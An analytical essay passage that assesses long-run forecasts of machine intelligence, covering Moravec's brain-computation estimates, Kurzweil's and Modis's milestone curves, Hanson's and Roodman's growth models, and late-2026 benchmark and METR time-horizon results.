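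Other surveys give much higher numbers because they sample different people. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Large firms employ many of these people, and a small firm may not know how its staff use chatbots. In August 2026, 86% of small-business owners in a Goldman Sachs survey said they used AI, but everyone surveyed had attended the bank's business training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

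The gap between using AI and reorganising work around it also appears in the national data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on the Census survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, only 50 to 60% used AI at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and use also explains how such different figures can all be right. According to Narayanan, around 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, total output per hour would rise by less than 0.9%.

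This view should be hardest to defend in software, because programmers took up AI early and can distribute their products immediately. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates that 22 to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026, about a year after such agents came into use. Factories switched to electric motors much more slowly.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happened to the extra code. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year to avoid comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI. The table shows average output after developers adopted three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and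 agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the apps were poor, or users need longer to find the good ones.

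Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. For a single stage of production in which the amount of human work stays the same, their kind of model puts a ceiling on the gain from making the automated work free and unlimited:

maximum output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times the original

Here s is the share of spending that went to the work before it was automated, and σ measures how easily more of that work can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the exponent one third. If writing code accounts for half the spending, unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26.

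The study covers public projects, not the software that companies write for themselves. Its adopters began using their tools by the end of 2025, so it reveals little about the agents of late 2026. Still, it is good evidence that people can be a bottleneck even in the industry where AI is most advanced.

### Why slow change is not the same as no change

The same formula shows how the bottleneck could disappear. With σ at 0.25, automating 90% of the work raises output by at most a factor of 2.2, and automating 99.9% raises it by at most a factor of 10. If machines do everything, s is 1 and the limit disappears. The bottleneck argument therefore holds only while some essential part of the work still needs people, and Moravec expected that need to end.

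Narayanan and Kapoor write that they do not know what will come after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could usefully prepare for factories but could not have foreseen computers. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast is therefore the kind of evidence that should worry them most, although faster research at one company doesn't show that hospitals or courts will change faster.

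*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress to something very like human-level AI within a few decades. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brains, and the post asks what they would move to once machines replaced brain power too.

The speed of adoption matters little to a claim about change over centuries. Farming spread across Europe at roughly a kilometre a year and took about three thousand years, but it still changed how nearly everyone there lived. Slow adoption does make a bad outcome easier to avoid, because it gives people time to notice mistakes and change the rules.

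### Religious hopes in technical language

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both describe the present world as deeply flawed and expect history to lead to a perfect new one, which people will enter in new bodies. In the technical version, the flaws are slow brains and ageing, computers provide the new world, and people gain new bodies by having their minds copied into machines. Geraci also did fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon and studied users of the virtual world Second Life. He concluded that these writers had inherited a religious way of thinking, and that their popular books helped robotics win prestige and funding.

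In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argued that computers near the end of a collapsing universe would bring the dead back to life, and he identified the universe's final state with God.

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar trained first as a chemist, was more concerned with the hope of escaping the body. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) opens with her horror at a scene in *Mind Children* in which a robot surgeon transfers a man's mind to a computer. To find out how anyone had come to think this possible, she studied the early conferences on cybernetics, the science of control and communication, and novels of the same period. At those conferences the physicist Donald MacKay proposed a theory of information that included its effect on the person receiving it. Shannon's theory, which left out meaning, made information easier to measure and prevailed. Hayles concluded that scientists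 had chosen to treat information as separate from any body, and that others later mistook this choice for a discovery about minds. She did not oppose technology, and she accepted that it was changing people, but she wanted them to use it without imagining that they could leave their bodies behind.

Her criticism would count against the argument no matter who made it. Engineers can copy a file between disks because they designed disks to store the same patterns, but this doesn't show that a mind is that kind of pattern.

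Geraci's comparison is different, because the origin of a belief usually tells us little about whether it is true. The Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny, dense beginning, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. Astronomers later found radiation left over from that early period, and his religion no longer mattered to the debate. Similarly, the evidence against Tipler's forecast was the measured expansion of the universe, not the forecast's resemblance to the resurrection.

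A belief's origin matters when the only reason to accept it is that somebody holds it. Suppose people who long for immortality would forecast it 90% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it were not. Someone who began with even odds should raise the probability to only 53% on hearing such a forecast. The enthusiasm of Kurzweil's readers is therefore poor evidence, but his claims about computing power need checking against the historical record.

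The comparison with religion can also be taken too far. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first superhuman system to kill everyone, with no paradise to follow, and a critic could call that an apocalypse as well. If hopeful and terrible forecasts both count as religious, the label can't help anyone decide between them. Sceptics' motives have been questioned too, though this doesn't refute their views. Stonier attributed their resistance to wounded pride, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

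### What each argument would rule out

If Searle is right, software alone cannot create a mind, and a copy of a person's brain program running on a computer would not understand anything. That would defeat many hopes of merging with machines, as well as Moravec's claim that robots would carry on human mental life, which also depends on whether machines can be conscious. Mindless machines could still take over the economy, and artificial minds built on some other principle might still be possible.

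If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is sound, an intelligence explosion could not remake society within a few years, however quickly models improved in the laboratory. Gradual disempowerment would still be possible, because it would happen through the slow adoption by companies and governments that they describe.

Geraci's work is at most a reason to trust forecasts less when they rest on the forecaster's conviction. Hayles's work removes one common reason for believing that minds can move between bodies. To rule out a transformation over the next thousand years, a sceptic would have to show that some essential work will always need people, or that people will always refuse to hand it over to machines.

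## Whether long historical trends support the forecasts

Writers who predict when superhuman machines will arrive usually do so by extending a historical trend. They have used the falling price of computing, the shrinking gaps between major events in history, and the growth of the world economy. In each case they fitted a formula to measurements of one thing and used it to draw a conclusion about another, machine intelligence.

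### Moravec's estimate of the brain

In *After Life*, Moravec used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate when an ordinary computer would match a human brain. Engineers understand the retina better than most of the brain because programs for robot vision do similar work.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image, such as whether it contains an edge or a moving spot, about ten times a second.
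2. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such report. The retina therefore does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, about the speed of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.
3. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gives 10¹³ instructions a second for the whole brain.
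4. A desktop computer ran about 10⁷ instructions a second, a million times too few.
5. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900. A million is a thousand times a thousand, so a desktop machine would match the brain in forty years, or around 2028.

At this rate, each extra factor of ten adds 6.7 years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) dropped the compromise and multiplied by the full ratio of volumes, 100,000, which raised the estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ and would have moved the date to 2035. But he also found that computer power was now doubling every year instead of every two, so he still expected cheap machines of this power in the 2020s.

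His earlier factor was probably better. He assumed the retina covered less than a square centimetre, whereas anatomists put it at about eleven square centimetres in area and a quarter of a millimetre thick. With those dimensions, the brain has only about 5,000 times the volume of the retina.

A more serious uncertainty is how closely a machine would have to imitate the brain. Moravec's 1998 figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together. Vision researchers had written such programs for the retina, but nobody had written them for the parts of the brain that plan a journey or follow an argument.

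Later estimates vary mainly with this choice. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2005. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the firing of every neuron would take about 10¹⁸, and simulating the electrical activity inside each neuron about 10²². In a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. The table applies Moravec's original rate to each figure, starting from the desktop machine of 1988 and treating the different kinds of operation as equal.

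| Estimate | Operations a second | Year a desktop machine gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2035 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 2041 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 2048 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2061 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, activity inside neurons | 10²² | 2088 |

The highest estimate for the brain is a billion times the lowest, yet the forecast dates are only sixty years apart. A forecast of this kind can be roughly right even if the estimate for the brain is very wrong, as long as the price of computing keeps falling at the same rate.

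In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected the cost of computing to fall at an increasing rate. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years before 1950 to two years, and then to one. He thought conventional chips would reach their limits by 2019, but that a new technology would replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. The speed-up did not last. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu compared 470 graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in 25 years, a little slower than Moravec had assumed in 1988.

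### Computing power and ability

Moravec argued that the ability of AI programs follows computing power, even though a computer can have the power of a brain and lack a program that uses it well. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) offers some evidence. It describes a "long stall" between 1960 and 1990, when the speed of AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second. Computers became far cheaper in those years, but research budgets shrank just as fast. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. When the power available to them rose in the 1990s, programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

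This history suggests that computing power matters a great deal, but that its price is a poor guide to how much researchers will use. Since about 2010, developers have increased the computing used to train their largest models roughly four- or fivefold a year, far faster than prices fell, because they were willing to spend more. A forecast based only on prices would have predicted too much progress before 1990 and too little after 2010.

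Moravec also used chess to check his estimate that the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of about 3 × 10¹² ordinary instructions a second, or about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported his figure. But he had no separate measurement of the fraction Kasparov applied. If the brain did 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same reasoning would put that fraction at about one part in 3,000, which is no less believable because the brain evolved to do other things.

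Chess is better evidence for the importance of software. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level result. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had examined about 200 million. Better programming had made up for a 10,000-fold difference in search speed. At the rate of hardware improvement Moravec gave in 1988, a gain that large would have taken about 27 years from hardware alone.

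AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, points out that Kurzweil accepts that machines also need better software. Yet he bases his date for the singularity, the 2040s, on the amount of hardware. He expects that the computing capacity built in a single year will by then be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. That forecast of capacity can be correct even if nobody knows how to use most of it.

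### Gaps between milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart covers a much longer period, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted each major event by how long ago it happened and how long it took for the next to follow. On his chart, the first complex cells appear two billion years after the first life, while the Web comes only fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil concluded that evolution has been accelerating all along, first in biology and then in technology.

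The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) explains how the choice of events can produce such a line even if history has not accelerated. Suppose somebody picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, and so on by powers of ten down to ten years ago. The gap after the first event is 900 million years, the next is 90 million, and the last is 90 years. Every gap is 90% of the time from the event to the present, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the events were.

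People tend to divide recent history into more events than distant history. Someone living in 1600 could have named a dozen upheavals of the previous century that a modern list-maker groups together as the Reformation, yet the modern list-maker lists radio, powered flight, nuclear weapons, the transistor and the Internet separately. A chart drawn in 1600 with the same habits would have shown change speeding up towards 1600.

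Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on which events he chose. He combined fifteen lists, including Carl Sagan's calendar of the cosmos and others from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and got the same pattern. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but these authors all lived at about the same time, so it cannot remove a shared tendency to remember recent events in more detail. Lists written in 1800 or 1900 would be a better check. If events in those lists also bunch up just before the date of writing, the bunching comes from the writers.

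The lists were also less independent than they look. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected most of them, says in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had sent him events without dates, and Modis added the dates. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from a biology professor's class assignment. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates.

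Even if the acceleration is real, the chart cannot be used to date future events. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended Kurzweil's line to August 2005, the month before the post appeared, and found that revolutionary inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a plot, because its time axis counts backwards from the present and does not include the future. He had meant it only to show past acceleration. For forecasts he used charts with an ordinary time axis, such as one showing how long telephones, televisions and mobile phones took to reach mass use.

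Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. But nobody has defined a year of progress well enough to check whether the rate has doubled since 2001.

### Modis's logistic curve

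Modis drew the opposite conclusion from much the same data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) assumed that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones on a list are about equally important, the change each one brings is

change = importance / years to the next milestone

The table applies this to some dates from a newer list in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), with importance set to 1.

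| Milestone | Next milestone | Gap in years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | *Homo sapiens* and speech | 400,000 | 0.0000025 |
| Industrial Revolution | Modern physics | 103 | 0.0097 |
| Modern physics | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | Internet | 46 | 0.022 |
| Internet | AI | 28 | 0.036 |

On this measure, the Internet changed human life 14,000 times as much as fire did. Modis derived this figure from the assumption that the listed events are equally important, not from studying fire or the Internet. If list-makers include smaller events as they approach the present, that assumption is false in a way that would produce this result.

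In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to 27 such values: an exponential and the bell-shaped rate of change of a logistic curve, which describes growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The logistic version fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. The 30% means that if the exponential were correct, random error would produce a fit at least this poor about three times in ten, so the data do not rule it out. Neither figure is the probability that its curve is right. The comparison also depends heavily on the most recent milestones, for which Modis had too few dates to measure the error and filled in an average.

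In Modis's 2012 version, the exponential curve puts the next three milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve puts them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. On the exponential curve, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis reports that none of the exponential's first three milestones had appeared, which he counts in favour of the logistic.

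Fitting a curve to historical milestones requires someone to decide what counts as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), and again in 2026, Modis used a new list of fourteen events, with AI as the latest milestone, dated to 2023. His earlier fit had no comparable milestone until 2033. The new fit puts the peak of change at about the present and the next milestone around 2050. A supporter of an exponential trend could be just as flexible and count the smartphone in 2007, deep learning in 2012 and chatbots in 2022.

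Modis himself grants that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern. At the end of the 2012 chapter, he recalls being told that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether people in a thousand years will have heard of either.

The historian Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fits a third formula to the same events. It is a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, here around 2029. The fit is extremely close. On such a curve, however, the time to the next event is proportional to the time left before the final date. A list-maker who spreads events evenly over powers of ten produces almost exactly the same spacing. We would therefore expect a close fit if the pattern came from the way people choose events. Korotayev doesn't expect infinite change and thinks the date more probably marks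 when global evolution begins to slow down.

### Why early data cannot decide

The difficulty of telling an exponential from a logistic does not come only from poor data. A logistic curve has the formula

L = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint it almost coincides with the exponential E = M × e^(a(t − t₀)). Combining the two formulas gives

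L = E / (1 + E/M)

so the gap between the curves depends only on how close the exponential has come to the ceiling.

| Exponential, as % of the ceiling | Matching logistic, as % of the ceiling | Logistic is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 33 | 33% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 400 | 80 | 80% |

Suppose measurements are accurate to within 10%, and the exponential curve has reached 5% of the logistic curve's ceiling. The data can't show whether the ceiling is 20 times the current level, a million times that level, or absent. After only 4.3 more doublings, the exponential would reach the ceiling, while the logistic would be at half of it. This would take less than nine years for a quantity that doubles every two years. The errors in the dates of ancient milestones are much larger than 10%.

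Modis argued that a process has no serious effects on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. He compared it to a seedling, which rabbits may still eat while it is below a tenth of the tree's full height. Once people notice the effects, he thought, the process can grow at most about fourteenfold. Computing is a clear counterexample, because cheap computers had already changed offices and factories by 1990, and computing power per dollar has grown more than a thousandfold since.

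Fitted ceilings can also be wrong. One of Modis's examples was cumulative US oil production, which had followed a logistic curve closely for decades and seemed to be approaching its limit. Shale drilling then roughly doubled annual production within about ten years. Kurzweil expects the same in computing, with a new technology starting a new curve whenever the old one flattens. Modis answers that a series of small logistic curves forms a larger one with its own ceiling. Both may be right, because Kurzweil agrees that limits exist but puts them far above the human level. The ceiling has to be estimated from physics and engineering, since the early part of the curve contains no information about its height.

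### Growth modes and growth explosions

Economic output is easier to define than progress or complexity, at least for recent centuries. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit estimates of world output over the past two million years well. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth in each was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. The last row of the table applies the two past speed-ups to a hypothetical fourth period.

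| Mode | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Possible next mode | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

Hanson's fitted curve approaches the doubling time given for industry, but the world economy has never doubled that quickly. If a fourth growth mode lasted about eight doublings, like the others, it would end within a few months.

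Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century. His caution is right, because the forecast relies on two past transitions, too few to show how much the next might differ. The forecast also depends on the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of 5 June 1998, Hanson expected a faster mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. Four days earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he had modelled investment supply and demand and concluded that fast growth might begin in about 150 years.

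David Roodman replaced the separate modes with a single process. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Leaving out the random shocks and a smaller term, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output, s is a constant and B is greater than zero. If B is one half, which is close to what the historical figures suggest, the doublings get shorter just as they do in Cunningham and colleagues' model when λ − β is 0.5, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman fitted the model to estimates going back to 10,000 BC, and its median date for infinite output was 2047.

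Infinite output is impossible, so the model has to fail before then, as Roodman recognised. It already overestimated growth in 2019. With B at one half and infinity 28 years away, it implied that the economy would double in about 8 years, then in another 6, then in another 4. World output was growing at about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, and growth has been similar in the mid-2020s.

Economists have a good explanation for the acceleration and its end. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. He tested this by comparing regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and found that those with more land and people had advanced further by 1500. This feedback ended in the twentieth century, when people in rich countries began having fewer children. Charles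 Jones showed in 2022 that if ideas come from people and the population shrinks, growth in living standards can stop.

Machines that have ideas could restore the feedback loop between economic growth and new ideas, since firms can build them as fast as they can pay for them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes this point, but finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely more on the very long acceleration or on the recent slowdown. Anyone who uses the long acceleration to predict explosive growth from AI has to assume that machines can take over the work of inventing. The models of AI research include the same feedback, which can't be tested against economic history from before computers.

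### The ancient data and Nordhaus's tests

In his 2020 paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the long acceleration happened at all. He pointed out that most figures for the distant past are guesses. Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BC, and scholars who estimate it often start from assumptions about how populations grow. A modest error in these estimates can reverse the trend.

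| Assumed population in AD 1 | Average doubling time before AD 1 | Average doubling time from AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 1,900 years | 1,300 years |
| 300 million | 1,700 years | 2,600 years |

Population growth speeds up after AD 1 if the world had 200 million people then, but slows down if it had 300 million, and both figures are within the range of scholars' estimates. Garfinkel thought the evidence was at least as consistent with slow, uneven growth under farming followed by a single great change, the Industrial Revolution, as with a steady acceleration over twelve thousand years. A single change gives much less reason to expect another than a steady acceleration would.

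A commenter on his post who had published a statistical model of this history largely agreed about the data, writing that they "are so bad" that advanced mathematics may be no more useful than informal argument. But the commenter still saw a reason to build full models. If a researcher says only that output follows some curve plus unexplained errors, any curve will fit, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the errors make up the difference. Data can count against a model only if the researcher specifies how large the errors can be and how one year's error affects the next.

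William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, used modern statistics rather than ancient data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to test whether computers were about to cause explosive growth. If machines can easily replace workers, for example, the owners of machines should receive a growing share of national income, and productivity should rise faster and faster. Five of his seven tests found no sign that explosive growth was approaching. In the other two, the trends moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that explosive growth would be about a century away.

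An advantage of these tests is that a sceptic and a believer can both say beforehand what result they expect. But his data end before companies began using language models widely. They show that ordinary computers had not started an explosion by then, but not what would happen with machines able to do most jobs. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered both the long-run data and such objections, and still gave at least a 10% chance of world growth above 30% a year at some point this century.

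### From a curve to the species

None of these curves includes the human species as a variable. Moravec's graph measures instructions per second per dollar. If it continues, desktop machines will pass 10¹³ instructions a second whether they then replace people, merge with them or assist them. Calculations of when digital data will equal the information in DNA also don't indicate which of these outcomes will follow.

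The milestone charts come closer, because they include the appearance of *Homo sapiens*. But they treat a new species and the printing press as the same kind of event, so even a reliable chart could predict only that something important will happen by a certain date. Modis expects biological engineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing around 2050, but his equation gives only the date. He chose these fields because researchers are working on them now.

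Hanson's growth modes provide a rough historical test of whether faster growth goes with a change of species. During his hunting mode, which lasted about two million years, *Homo erectus* appeared, brains grew substantially and modern humans evolved, while output kept doubling at the same slow average pace. Growth later accelerated greatly with farming and again with industry, but neither produced a new species.

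## How the dated forecasts have turned out

Some of the dates that forecasters reached by extending a curve have now passed. Moravec's forecasts are the most instructive because he predicted the same thing several times over 25 years, explained his calculation each time, and later published an account of how his answers had changed.

### Moravec's moving dates

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer judge distances with cameras, and concluded that computers were far too slow for human-level intelligence. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought they were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The table shows the forecasts that Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

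| Time of forecast | Brain's operations a second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹², from counting switching operations | A million linked chips, in a project on the scale of Apollo costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories receive | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³, scaled up from the retina | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
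| 1998 | 10¹⁴, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's forecast date slipped by about forty years between 1974 and the mid-1980s. His larger estimate of the brain's computing power added only 6.7 years, at the rate of progress he used in *Mind Children*. But he had also stopped expecting anyone to spend billions of dollars. Going from a $3 billion project to a $10,000 computer requires prices to fall 300,000-fold, which takes about 37 years at the same rate. His main error was in guessing what governments would pay for, which he could not have predicted from computing prices.

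*The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) also based a forecast on evolution. Moravec noted that about 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and those vertebrates from humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected further thirty-year steps to bring semi-intelligent machines by 1980 and "truly smart machines by 2010". By 2010 chess programs could beat any grandmaster, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. The even spacing depended on which inventions he chose to list, and the milestone charts have the same weakness.

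### Computers on time, robots late

Moravec's hardware forecasts have been largely accurate. In 1989 he expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second in a little over twenty years, and several did by the early 2000s. Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. A graphics card that cost about $700 in 2017 reaches 10¹³, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 for $2,000, reaches 10¹⁴. A $1,000 computer of that power by 2030 looks plausible. The comparison favors his forecasts in one respect, because graphics chips reach these speeds only when they do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once.

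The supercomputers of the early 2000s were as powerful as a human brain by Moravec's 1988 estimate, but nobody had a program that made them intelligent. Moravec pointed out that roboticists could not use these machines anyway. His own company, Seegrid, was building self-navigating vehicles with computers he rated about as powerful as a guppy's brain.

His forecasts for robots were much less accurate. In *After Life*, Moravec expected affordable general-purpose robots by about 2000. They would climb stairs on five wheels with telescoping legs, handle objects with three-fingered hands and eventually cost less than a small car. Small firms would sell programs for cleaning bathrooms, cooking gourmet meals or weeding lawns, as they did for personal computers. By 2020 the robots would have a "world simulator", a program with general knowledge of everyday things such as taps and kitchen cupboards.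 A robot could then learn to avoid a real staircase by falling down a simulated one. By 2030 robots would also be able to reason, using software from the AI industry.

| Moravec's forecast in 1989 | His date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | About 2000 | Over 25 years late |
| World simulators for robots | About 2020 | Partial and late |
| Strong reasoning available for purchase | About 2030 | Largely achieved, and early |

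The first home robots to sell in large numbers, starting in 2002, only vacuumed floors. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they too do only one job. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot with arms and legs, and said that remote human operators would guide it through chores it had not learned. Simulators have come closer to what Moravec described. Engineers often train robots in simulated rooms, and in August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates a scene a user can explore and keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

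Machine reasoning has therefore arrived before the robots that Moravec expected to use it. He wrote that robotics would bring "the fastest progress on the hardest problems", but the fastest progress came from programs that learned from text. This matters for his argument about succession because a machine that can prove theorems but can't repair a power station still depends on people.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

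OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has some of the strongest results on reasoning. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3, an independent test by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system copes with something new. The test consists of games whose rules and goal the player must work out by trying things. Ordinary people can solve all the games.

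ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With those features and at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, and that forecast failed within months. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

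To measure how long a task AI systems can handle, METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has each system attempt the tasks several times. A system's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which a curve of its success rate crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can work alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

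In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. The increase from 110 minutes to 16 hours is just over three doublings in roughly a year, although METR enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. It also explains that the tasks are tidier than real work and that AI systems do worse on messy ones.

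Statisticians have questioned how to interpret the time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, whereas longer tasks became steadily harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low, so the trend is better established than any particular horizon.

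In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), progress remained exponential on some abilities, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an idea was good.

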